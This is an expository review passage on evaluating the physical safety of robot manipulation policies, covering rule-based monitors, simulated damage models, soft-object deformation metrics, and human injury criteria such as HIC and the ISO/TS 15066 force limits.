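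The general force rule applies the same 200-newton limit as the two furniture rules, and it covers every contact that the benchmark retains, so any episode that breaks a furniture rule also breaks the general one. Switching off the arm–furniture rule for drawers therefore changes no verdict, since the general rule still limits a finger's force on the handle to 200 newtons. The pair labels help to diagnose what the robot hit, but they would affect the verdict only if the limits differed, as with the stricter 50-newton limit that Fan and colleagues list as an alternative for fragile held objects.

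Tags determine which rules apply. A tag records a fact about the task, the object or the simulator, for example that the robot holds something, that the object cannot spill, or that the recording includes joint torque. Most task tags come from seven templates, which cover actions such as picking and placing, turning a knob and opening a drawer. A rule applies if all the tags it requires are present and no tag that invalidates it is present. There are no exceptions for individual tasks or policies.

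For bottle insertion, a tag for extreme tilt switches off the 15-degree rule, which would otherwise trigger a false alarm on every successful insertion. But this leaves no tilt limit, so the robot could turn the bottle upside down on the way to the rack. Keeping the 15-degree limit during the approach and allowing perhaps 70 degrees at the rack would protect the bottle better. None of the templates covers wiping, so a designer would have to add one and choose a force limit for the cloth.

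Fan and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw. Their rules score whole episodes, so a tag that invalidates a rule for one part of a task turns it off for the whole task. Four LIBERO tasks combine two kinds of action. In one, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. The knob has to move, so the rule on bystander movement is off, and the robot can push other objects aside with the pot without breaking that rule. They accept such misses to avoid false alarms.

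### Monitors for the order of events

Temporal logic offers a way to attach a rule to part of an episode. Huang and colleagues use linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language for stating how yes-or-no facts may change over a sequence of steps. Their basic rule for a stable grasp is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{grasped}\rightarrow(\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})\big)$$

Here **G** means "at every step", the arrow means "if, then", and **U** means "until", so the formula requires that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it. Software converts the formula into a finite automaton, which changes state according to the facts at each control step and enters a rejecting state once a violation is certain. The same language can express requirements that a list of permitted pairs cannot, such as reaching into a drawer only when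 it is fully open or letting go of a plate only once it is inside the cabinet.

Taken literally, the grasp formula can flag a correct grasp and miss an accidental drop. If the episode ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, the formula is violated because no release has occurred. If the object slips out of the fingers and lands, the data may record the slip as a release, so no violation is flagged. Huang and colleagues correct the first error with a "weak until", which also accepts a grasp that stays stable to the end. For the second, they add a separate rule that a drop must be a proper release. After such repairs, their ten readable templates became 20 working rules built from 52 yes-or-no facts.

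Their contact rule tolerates forbidden contact for up to 20 control steps, or one second. They tested other values against 100 verdicts confirmed by a human reviewer. The rule matched all of them at values up to 20 steps, but only 75% at 40. A one-second tolerance filters out brief flickers, but it can also miss a short, hard blow. In Fan and colleagues' recordings, force typically stayed above 200 newtons for only one to four steps.

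*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logic on its own 200 household tasks, built in OmniGibson so that a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely. It uses only rules whose violation can be traced to an exact step. After a violation, its monitor stays in the rejecting state for the rest of the episode. Huang and colleagues instead pair each rule with a recovery condition that resets the monitor, so they can count repeated violations and divide them by the number of times the rule applied. A permanent verdict suits lasting damage, such as a broken glass, while resetting suits contact that can recur, such as an arm that leans on a cupboard, backs off and leans again.

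Peng and colleagues also ignore any violation that occurs before the policy first touches a task object, because it reflects the starting scene. Bad starting scenes seem to be rare, at least in the older benchmarks, since only 17 of Fan and colleagues' 22,500 episodes began in violation. Inaction is a bigger problem, because a policy can look safe by not touching the task objects. Policies without extra training on ManiGuard's tasks looked 78 to 83% safe, but in the episodes where they did touch a task object, they broke a rule 30 to 54% of the time.

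Both sets of monitors return yes or no for each rule, so neither measures how hard the robot pushed. SafeVLA-Bench's limits and severity index give more information about force-related harm. The temporal rules look clearly better for harm that depends on the order of events, such as releasing a plate too early.

### When every policy breaks a rule

A rule that every policy breaks may be a bad rule. Fan and colleagues test for this by computing, for each task q,

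$$SI(q)=\min_{m}\ \Pr[\text{violation}\mid\text{success on } q \text{ by policy } m]$$

This is the lowest share of unsafe successes among the policies that completed a task. It was above zero on 26 of the 58 tasks, which means every policy that completed one of those tasks broke a rule in at least one success. It was at least 20% on 15 tasks and above 50% on four. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, it was 100%, so every success by every policy broke a rule.

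Chance alone probably doesn't explain most of the 26. Each LIBERO task had 18 policies with 20 attempts each. If every attempt succeeded and had a 10% chance of breaking a rule, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one policy had no violations, making the minimum zero. The violations must therefore be common across policies, but as Fan and colleagues point out, they could still be avoidable. Sixteen of the 18 LIBERO policies were trained only by supervised imitation, so they may have learned the same faults.

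Two of the four worst tasks are turning a knob in LIBERO (89.5%) and pressing a microwave's start button in RoboCasa-365 (57.1%). In the knob task, only the rules on peak force, joint torque and self-collision apply. No policy broke the torque rule, and self-collision hardly ever occurs among successes in that group of tasks, so nearly all the violations must come from exceeding the 200-newton force limit. A real stove knob should turn with far less force, so it is more likely that policies jam the gripper against the knob or that the simulator exaggerates brief impacts. Raising the limit to 500 newtons would hide much of the problem. Across RoboCasa-365, it reduces the average share of successes with a violation from 46% to 26%.

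Repeating a task from the same starting state better separates contact the task needs from contact the policy could have avoided. Fan and colleagues ran the policy π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states in one group of LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 1,577 of the 1,600 runs but broke a rule in 202 of those successes, almost always by moving an object that wasn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres. In 170 of the 202 cases, the policy had also succeeded safely from the same starting state. The task did not force those 170 violations, so the policy is at fault, unless the 5-millimetre limit is too strict. On one task, though, every success from three of the starting states was unsafe.

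As another check, Huang and colleagues ran their monitors on recordings of people steering the robots. People broke applicable rules 0.73% of the time on RoboCasa-365 and 0.10% on LIBERO, while the policies broke them 6.6% and 0.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people because all the demonstrations succeeded, while the policies' episodes include failures, which carry more risk. Even so, it suggests that most of these tasks can be completed safely under Huang and colleagues' rules. Checking demonstrations of the drawer-to-counter task against Fan and colleagues' rules would help to settle that case. If people also break those rules every time, the rules or the scene need changing.

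Sometimes the task clearly causes the violation. Huang and colleagues use a contamination rule that some RoboCasa-365 tasks trigger whatever the policy does, because the robot has to handle raw food. They treat this result as a property of the benchmark.

Peng and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by providing 40 demonstrations for each of their 200 tasks, made by a motion planner or a human operator. They keep a demonstration only if it completes the task without breaking a rule, so every task has a known safe solution. In two of the six task families, no policy completed more than 2% of attempts safely, even after training on these demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, the rules in those families would look impossible to follow. The remaining explanations are that the policies learned badly or lacked information the planner or operator had.

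## Estimating damage to objects

A demonstration can follow every rule and still crack a plate, because the rules limit forces, movements and angles rather than damage. Damage is a lasting harmful change, such as a crack, a dent, a burn or a short circuit. Most robot simulators cannot produce such changes because they model objects as rigid bodies, so a simulated wine glass stays whole however fast it hits the floor. A designer therefore has to estimate damage from quantities the simulator does compute.

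### Six proxies for damage

Each of these proxies suits some objects, and each can raise a false alarm or miss real harm.

| Proxy | Objects it suits | False alarm | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Brittle things that crack under a knock or a squeeze | A steel saucepan pressed hard onto a hob | A fork scratching a non-stick pan with a few newtons |
| Impact speed or drop height | Crockery, glass and electronics that may fall | A mug dropped onto a folded towel | A glass crushed slowly in the gripper |
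| Displacement | Bystander objects that stand near an edge or topple easily | A glass nudged 6 mm across a counter | An egg cracked where it lies |
| Tilt | Open containers of liquid | An empty cup carried on its side | A full cup held upright but jerked sideways |
| Slip in the gripper | Smooth or heavy things that would break if dropped | A bottle that slides 3 cm and then holds | A paper cup crushed by a grip too tight to slip |
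| Deformation | Bread, fruit and soft packaging | A sponge squeezed flat | A wine glass, which cracks with almost no visible bending |

An object that falls from a height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 1 metre per second from 5 centimetres and 4 metres per second from 80 centimetres. A simulator can compute this speed without solving for any contact, so errors in its force readings don't affect it. But the force of the impact also depends on the surface, which the speed doesn't account for. A 300-gram mug that falls 80 centimetres lands with about 2.4 joules of kinetic energy. If it stops within 1 millimetre, the average force is about 2,400 newtons. If it lands on a folded towel that gives way by 2 centimetres, the average force is about 120 newtons.

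The right tilt limit depends on how full the container is. In a straight-sided cup with a radius of 4 centimetres, liquid 1 centimetre below the rim spills at 14 degrees, just under the 15-degree limit that Fan and colleagues use. Liquid 5 centimetres below the rim spills at about 51 degrees. A tilt limit also doesn't account for acceleration. If the arm accelerates an upright cup sideways at 2.6 metres per second squared, the liquid's surface settles at 15 degrees to the rim, even though the cup's tilt is zero.

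Training needs to penalize slip and force together, because a policy can reduce slip by squeezing harder and reduce force by loosening its grip until the object falls.

### From contact force to lost health

DamageSim, the damage software in OopsieVerse, combines forces into a single estimate for each object. Balaji and colleagues give every link (a rigid part, such as a cabinet door or a robot finger) a health of 100. At each physics step, the software reads the contact forces f_k on the link and the link's acceleration. It splits each force into a part along the direction of the acceleration, â, and a part at right angles to it, and then adds up the sizes of each:

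$$F_{\parallel}=\sum_k\left|f_k\cdot\hat a\right|,\qquad F_{\perp}=\sum_k\left\|f_k-(f_k\cdot\hat a)\,\hat a\right\|$$

The split is meant to separate impacts from squeezing. When a falling mug hits the floor, the floor's push and the mug's acceleration both point upwards, so the push goes into F∥. Steady pressing and pinching, which change the object's motion little or not at all, are meant to go into F⊥. Opposing grip forces do not cancel because the software adds force magnitudes instead of vectors.

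The next step weights the two sums, subtracts a threshold and converts any excess into lost health:

$$\varepsilon=\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp},\qquad d=\Lambda\,\max(0,\ \varepsilon-E)$$

Here ε is the load, E is the threshold below which the load does no damage, and Λ is the number of health points lost per step for each newton above E. The weights α, for blows, and β, for squeezes, reflect how an object tends to fail. In Balaji and colleagues' published settings, a wineglass has an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, so a blow counts twice as much as a squeeze of the same force. A box of crackers has an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.8, so a squeeze counts eight times as much as a blow.

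The software subtracts d from the link's health and sets the object's health to that of its least healthy link. A cabinet with one ruined door therefore counts as ruined, which is reasonable. But once one door's health is down to 40, the robot can reduce the other door's health to 40 without changing the cabinet's. A cost based on the damage d at each link would include the damage to the second door.

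The split is undefined when the acceleration is zero, because a zero vector has no direction. Balaji and colleagues' equations don't cover this case, although it occurs whenever a gripper holds something still. The sensible convention is to count the whole force as F⊥. Very small accelerations are also a problem, because tiny vibrations from the solver can set the direction. For example, if two fingers press on a motionless wineglass with 10 newtons each, a vibration at right angles to the squeeze gives a load of 0.5 × 20 = 10 newtons, below the glass's threshold of 15. A vibration along the squeeze gives a load of 20 newtons, and the glass is destroyed. Setting a minimum acceleration, below which all force counts as F⊥, would remove this problem.

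The model would still misclassify some blows. When a gripper comes down hard on a glass on a shelf, the glass barely accelerates because the shelf pushes back. The model can treat the blow largely as a squeeze and assign it up to half the weight it should have.

### The same squeeze at two step lengths

As an illustration, suppose an object has a threshold of 20 newtons and loses 0.5 points per excess newton per step, with both weights set to 1 and each force lying wholly in one component. A 60-newton blow lasting one step removes 0.5 × (60 − 20) = 20 points. A 30-newton squeeze removes only 5 points per step, but after 20 steps the object has lost 100 points and is destroyed. This model of gradual damage suits cardboard better than glass.

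Like any sum of forces over time steps, the total depends on the step length Δt. If the designer halves Δt, the same squeeze lasts 40 steps and does 200 points of damage, twice the object's full health. Halving Λ to 0.25 brings the damage back to 100 points. The designer can make this adjustment automatic by choosing a rate λ per second and setting Λ = λΔt.

Rescaling doesn't fully correct the cost of a blow. When a solver stops the object within one step, it reports a force of J/Δt, where J is the impulse of the blow. The damage is then

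$$d=\lambda\,\Delta t\left(\frac{J}{\Delta t}-E\right)=\lambda\,(J-E\,\Delta t)$$

The 60-newton blow has a cost of 20 points at the original step length and 25 at half that length, and the cost approaches 30 as the steps get shorter. Without rescaling, halving the step length would raise the cost from 20 to 50.

### Heat and liquid

In the thermal model, an object outside its safe temperature range loses health in proportion to the number of degrees outside the range. In the published settings, the robot's upper limit is 40 degrees and it loses 1 point of health per step for each degree above that, so at 60 degrees it loses all its health in five steps. OmniGibson provides only one temperature per object, so the model cannot distinguish a hot fingertip from a hot robot.

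The fluid model counts the liquid particles touching each link. A laptop takes no damage from up to 20 particles, then loses 5 points per extra particle per step, so 24 particles destroy it in five steps. Particle size is a simulation setting. If a user halves the diameter, the same spill contains about eight times as many particles, so the limit of 20 represents much less water. The heat and liquid rates are also per step, so they need the same rescaling as the mechanical rate.

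### What the experiments found

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, without further training on their tasks. They counted a completion as safe only if DamageSim recorded no damage. Health in the table is the environment's average over an episode, out of 100.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
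| Pick up scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |

The first four tasks ran in OmniGibson and the rest in RoboCasa. Each task reportedly had 30 trials, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 trials better. With 25 trials, GR00T would have opened the microwave door 23 times, but only once safely. Requiring no damage at all is strict, but an average health of 34 means the damage went beyond scratches. The stove's 0.2 may be a fraction of 1, which would make it 22 on the scale of the other rows.

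In the task of moving an item to the microwave, the success-but-unsafe rate was zero because every successful attempt was safe. But average health was only 29, so most of the damage must have occurred in failed attempts, which a score based only on successes would exclude.

Balaji and colleagues also used the damage signal in reinforcement learning, subtracting a weighted damage penalty from the task reward. When they trained a policy from scratch to put down a plate, it completed the task safely in more than 80% of attempts with the penalty and almost none without it. Without the penalty, the policy learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target. In the other two experiments, reinforcement learning with the penalty raised an existing policy's safe completion rate from 13% to 33% on shelving a cereal box and from 20% to 100% on moving a cup of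 water. These two results are weaker evidence for the penalty's effect, because the baseline was the policy before any reinforcement learning.

Balaji and colleagues had to choose the size of the penalty separately for each task. They used a weight of 2 for the plate and 1 for the cup, and for the cereal box they rescaled the damage to match a task reward of 1. They also describe damage as a cost with a budget, measured in lost health, but these experiments use the fixed penalty.

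Imitation learning benefited from the same signal. Human operators recorded half the demonstrations with on-screen health bars, which showed damage even to objects outside the camera's view. One policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the countertop in every attempt, but only 35% of attempts were safe. Training only on episodes in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above substantially raised the share of safe completions across the five tasks.

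All of these results use DamageSim both to guide training and to score the outcome. In a test on a real Franka Panda arm, Balaji and colleagues instead judged safety by eye, counting a toppled fragile object or water on a laptop as unsafe. They trained two policies in simulation, one on the filtered demonstrations and one only on demonstrations recorded without health bars. Each policy then made 20 attempts on the real arm, half shelving a cereal box and half pouring water. The policy trained on filtered data behaved unsafely in 3 attempts (15%) and the other in 15 (75%), a difference too large to put down to chance. The policies completed the task in 75% and 70% of attempts, respectively. Because the filtered set also contained demonstrations recorded with health bars, the test doesn't separate the benefit of filtering from that of showing operators the damage.

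### Thresholds set by hand

The Franka test shows that a policy trained to avoid simulated damage topples and spills less in reality, but not that a wineglass breaks at 15 newtons. Balaji and colleagues set the parameters for each object by hand. Their stated aim is a physically grounded proxy for unsafe interaction, not an exact model of each material. Users can start from the values for a similar object and adjust them.

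Some of the published values look odd. A beer bottle has the same 15-newton threshold as a wineglass, while a wine bottle and a water glass have thresholds of 50 newtons. Λ is 100 for all four, so exceeding the threshold by 1 newton for a single step destroys the object, and the graded damage formula works almost as a yes-or-no test. The robot's weight for blows is 0.01 and its threshold is 70 newtons, so a blow along the direction of acceleration would have to reach 7,000 newtons before it counted as damage.

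The default threshold is 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms. Under the equations, a 5-kilogram pot with default settings loses almost 2 points per step while standing on a counter. This may be why the furniture has such small weights (0.1 for a pedestal table and 0.001 for a stand). The table of settings has no row for the egg in the egg-lifting task. If the default applies, an egg loses 1 point per step when a gripper presses on its shell with 20 newtons from each side, so it breaks down gradually over 100 steps instead of cracking at once.

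Small errors in the thresholds can be tolerable when training a gentler policy, because the damage signal mostly has to rank rough handling above careful handling, and the Franka test suggests that it does. They matter much more when someone reads "4% safe" as an estimate of how often a real microwave would survive, because different thresholds could give a very different percentage.

A designer can ask a vision-language model for damage ratings instead of setting values by hand. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour gave several of these models 100 images of an object or substance about to collide with a robot and asked for the risk of damage to each on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings varied between models, but Kiemel and colleagues found that the models could produce plausible ones across eight categories of object.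 This could save a lot of manual work in a kitchen with hundreds of objects. However, the designer would still have to find out what force in newtons each rating corresponds to.

To calibrate a damage model against real breakage, a laboratory could squeeze a few dozen eggs between instrumented fingers, record the force at which each one cracks, and repeat the test with drops. Because the eggs would crack at different forces, the result would be a curve giving the probability of breakage at each load. A designer could set the damage threshold at the load that cracks, say, 1% of eggs. To check the model, the laboratory would then need to test a second batch of eggs and compare the number that broke with the simulated damage.

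### Soft objects

For bread or fruit, a designer can measure the change of shape directly if the simulator models it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftVTBench*, built a benchmark in Isaac Sim with ten soft objects, six of them pastries. It uses the finite element method, which divides an object into small connected pieces and tracks the points (nodes) where they meet. The evaluator removes the object's overall movement and rotation, so that carrying a pastry doesn't count as squashing it. It then computes

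$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert u_i\rVert^2}$$

where u_i is the remaining displacement of node i, n is the number of nodes, and L is the diagonal of the box that originally enclosed the object. An episode violates the deformation rule if D exceeds the object's tolerance at any moment, even if the object springs back.

To set the tolerance, Jing and colleagues had a scripted gripper grasp, lift and hold each object at a range of grip widths. They took the peak deformation from every stable grasp and used the 90th percentile. The tolerances range from 7.1% to 11.2% of the diagonal. They were fixed before training, so nobody could tune them to favour a policy. However, they measure how much objects deform in stable grasps, and Jing and colleagues state that they are not thresholds for real damage. A pastry that crumbles at 3% could still be given a higher tolerance if the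 gripper squeezed it further than that during stable grasps.

Averaging over the whole object can also hide a local dent. If a finger pushes 5% of a loaf's nodes in by 20 millimetres and leaves the rest in place, the root-mean-square displacement is about 4.5 millimetres. If the loaf's diagonal is 200 millimetres, D is about 2.2%, which is well within every tolerance, but most people would call the loaf damaged.

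Three policies, each trained with and without touch sensors, attempted two sets of ten tasks. Across the 12 combinations, 0.7% to 24% of successful episodes exceeded the tolerance. Excluding these episodes reversed the ranking of Diffusion Policy with and without touch on one set of tasks. It put the object in the basket in 40.0% of episodes with touch and 37.4% without, but did so within the tolerance in 30.4% with touch and 33.6% without. The tolerance was achievable, since none of the 2,000 demonstrations with soft objects exceeded it.

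In an early version that Jing and colleagues released in July 2026, π0.5 without touch completed 70.4% of episodes on the equivalent set of tasks but only 21.4% safely, so about 70% of its successes were unsafe. In the August version, the same kind of policy with the same open-or-close gripper control exceeded the tolerance in about 10% of its successes. The July version set the tolerance at half the largest deformation seen in a stable grasp and also counted any drop as unsafe. These criteria can't explain the whole difference, because the median July episode deformed the object by 10.65% of its diagonal, which exceeds eight of the ten August tolerances. The demonstrations and some of the objects also changed, and the August policies probably handled the objects more gently.

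The July version also credited touch with raising safe completion from 21.4% to 35.6%, but the policy with touch could set the gripper to any width, while the one without touch could only open or close it. When Jing and colleagues separated the two factors in August, again with π0.5, finer gripper control did more than touch to protect the pastries on these tasks. With open-or-close control, adding touch raised the share of episodes that succeeded within the tolerance only from 27.2% to 28.0%. Continuous control raised it to 38.4% without touch and 35.0% with touch.

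Jing and colleagues save the deformation at every control step as well as the result of each episode. Anyone who measures how far a real pastry can bend before it tears can therefore rescore the same episodes without rerunning the policies.

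## Injury measures from robot crash tests and safety standards

Engineers can't injure people to find out how much force they withstand, so they rely on crash-test dummies, cadavers, animal tissue and volunteers who stop the test when pressure begins to hurt. Car engineers developed their injury measures for serious injuries, while the volunteer studies measured the pressure at which pain starts. Much of the harm a robot arm can do, such as a cut hand or a broken cheekbone, falls between these levels of severity.

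The same force can be harmless or harmful depending on the contact. A thigh tolerates more force than a face, and a hand that can move away is hit less hard than one trapped against a shelf. The area of contact also matters. At the same energy, a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball causes dull pain or none (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

### The Head Injury Criterion

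Robot researchers first borrowed an injury measure from the car industry, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which dates from 1971. It turns the acceleration of a dummy's head into a score:

$$\text{HIC}=\max_{t_1<t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here a is the size of the acceleration in g (multiples of gravitational acceleration), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of the interval that gives the highest score. In the common version, HIC36, this interval can last at most 36 milliseconds. An acceleration of 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores about 177. The score rises in proportion to the duration, but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by 5.7.

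In *The “DLR Crash Report”*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues interpret the score using the limits of Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme. A score of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of a serious injury or worse, and 1,000 to a 20% chance. A serious injury is level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from none to fatal.

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes a unit error in the first robotics papers to use the HIC, from 2004. Their calculations used acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Because the HIC raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this makes the score about 300 times too high, so a gentle bump can look deadly.

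### Crash tests with robot arms

In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) measured the risk directly at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. They tested a 14-kilogram robot arm that their employer, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), had built to work close to people. The arm struck a Hybrid III, a standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 4 kilograms in the direction of the blow. Every injury index for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of Euro NCAP's safest band.

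The same arm then hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and 1.5 metres per second on the head, without injuring him. The robot was programmed to continue its movement after each contact.

Heavier robots gave similar results. Haddadin and colleagues repeated the head impacts with three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, using a simplified copy of the dummy's head. At its full speed of 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest robot scored 246, which they estimate as a 3.6% chance of serious injury. The lightest scored even lower than the DLR arm because its tool was on a breakaway mount and only 1.4 kilograms took part in the impact.

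A simple model explains why the robot's weight matters so little. It treats the robot and the head as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh and bone at the point of contact. If they meet at speed v, the greatest force is

$$F_{\max}=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The reduced mass μ is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. As the robot gets heavier, μ approaches the mass of the head and the force levels off. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90% of the maximum force. They compare being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at that speed, which is painful but very unlikely to be fatal.

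These low scores don't rule out injury. The contact forces in the tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. In simulations with the stiffest bone values in the literature, heavy robots could break every facial and skull bone studied except the forehead at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. The HIC hardly reflects such fractures, because its designers wanted to separate life-threatening head injuries from the rest. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) note that no service robot of the time exceeded the HIC's critical values. A cost based on the HIC would therefore be close to zero for nearly everything a household arm does, including collisions that break a person's nose.

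In crash tests by Haddadin and colleagues, the chest was more vulnerable than the head. When the two heaviest robots hit a full dummy at a little over 4 metres per second, chest compression reached potentially lethal levels even though the dummy was free to move. The trunk is heavy and takes time to start moving, so the robot can crush it before it moves away. At 2 metres per second, the heaviest robot produced a result just above the lowest injury band.

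The tests also show that stopping the robot on contact can't soften a hard impact. The force on the dummy's head peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the robot's joints had risen much. Haddadin and colleagues tried several reactions, including one triggered almost instantly by an accelerometer at the point of impact, but none lowered the injury scores because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy in time. Soft padding did reduce the impact.

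### Clamping and sharp tools

Robot mass becomes very important when the person can't move away. If a wall holds the head still, m_H is effectively infinite, so μ equals the robot's effective mass and the force keeps growing with the square root of that mass. Haddadin and colleagues simulated impacts at 2 metres per second to a clamped head, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact.

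| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Force on the upper jaw | Force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (DLR arm) | 4 kg | 1,200 N | 3,500 N |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2,200 N | 6,900 N |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5,100 N | 16,300 N |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23,600 N | 86,300 N |

All of these blows would break the bone except the DLR arm's to the forehead. The forces follow the square-root rule fairly closely. For example, the third robot's effective mass is 5.6 times the second's. The square root of 5.6 is about 2.4, and both forces are 2.3 to 2.4 times as large. At 1 metre per second, the DLR arm's force on the upper jaw falls to about 600 newtons, just below the 660 newtons that Haddadin and colleagues take as the jaw's breaking point.

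A light, slow arm can also be dangerous when it is almost straight. As the elbow straightens, modest joint torques produce a very large force along the arm. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rigid arm could break a trapped person's upper jaw even if it made contact 27 centimetres before full extension. Collision detection works well here because the force builds up slowly, although it was useless against fast blows. With a detection threshold of 10% of maximum torque, that distance shrank to about 2 centimetres.

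In physical tests with the dummy, the arm did not exceed the tolerance limits, because the dummy's chest gave way or the arm's torque limits triggered a stop. A slow squeeze hardly accelerates the head, so the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) can fail to detect it. Haddadin and colleagues recommend measuring contact force and chest compression instead. They also cite a report from a US car workers' union in which most robot-related injuries involved clamping.

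All of these tests used blunt contact. A blade can do serious harm with much less force because it presses on a tiny area. The DLR group tested sharp tools on biological tissue in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, a robot stabbed and cut a lump of silicone, a dead pig's leg and the study leader's arm. Some of the damage to the silicone and the pig's leg would have been lethal in a person. The researchers used collision detection to halt the blade. Stopping early helps more with a blade than with a blunt blow, because the depth of a cut depends on how far the tool travels after first contact.

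### Pain limits in ISO/TS 15066

Industrial standards use a stricter criterion than fracture. The 2006 version of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work with people if it met any one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 metres per second, 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of static force. Haddadin and colleagues objected that the limits had no biomechanical basis and were more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts. A single speed limit also doesn't account for whether a padded forearm or a screwdriver hits the person.

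ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, replaced the single set of limits with separate limits for each part of the body. These limits apply to power and force limiting, the only one of the specification's four modes of collaboration that provides for contact between a person and a moving robot. The table gives a selection of them. Each body region contains several measurement points with their own pressure limits, and the table shows the lowest for each region.

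| Body region | Sustained force | Brief force | Lowest sustained pressure | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No separate limit | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No separate limit | 110 N/cm² | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 180 N/cm² | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
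| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220 N/cm² | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

Brief (transient) contact lasts less than half a second, while sustained (quasi-static) contact lasts longer and typically involves clamping. The specification sets the force and pressure limits for transient contact at twice those for quasi-static contact, except on the head. A collision can include both kinds, with a sharp peak at first contact followed by a steady push, so the force has to stay under the higher limit during the peak and under the lower one afterwards.

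Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to two sources. The first is a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly increased the pressure on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults to find the level at which pain began. The second is an earlier set of recommendations from the German accident insurers on forces that carry a low risk of minor injury. Both cover only slow, sustained loads. The limits are doubled for brief contact because of separate evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better.

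Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits are cautious for healthy adults. The Mainz study offers less assurance about toddlers and frail older people, whom a household robot may encounter. ISO/TS 15066 states that its data are limited and may need revision. Zanella and colleagues cite newer experiments that measure pain during actual impacts and distinguish the point where pain begins from the most a person will tolerate.

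The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard on integrating robots into workplaces, includes the contact limits unchanged in its Annex M. It also applies the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the arm together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer to a robot by itself. By that reasoning, an arm that shelves plastic cups safely must be reassessed before it handles kitchen knives.

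### From a force limit to a permitted speed

A force limit tells the robot only after contact that it was moving too fast. The two-mass model converts the limit into a speed that the robot can check beforehand. Zanella and colleagues derive it from energy. The robot meets a body part that is at rest, and the flesh compresses until both move at the same speed. At that moment, the kinetic energy that has gone into the flesh is ½μv². A spring compressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal at the force limit gives

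$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\text{limit}}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the body part and the robot do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce.

Take an arm with 14 kilograms of moving parts that carries a gripper and glass weighing 1 kilogram. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load, which gives 8 kilograms. For a hand of 0.6 kilograms, μ is 8 × 0.6 / 8.6 = 0.56 kilograms. The stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre and the limit for brief contact is 280 newtons:

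$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{0.56\times 75{,}000}}\approx 1.4\ \text{m/s}$$

Now suppose the person's hand is flat against the shelf when the gripper arrives. It can't recoil, so μ becomes the robot's full 8 kilograms, and the sustained limit of 140 newtons applies:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{140}{\sqrt{8\times 75{,}000}}\approx 0.18\ \text{m/s}$$

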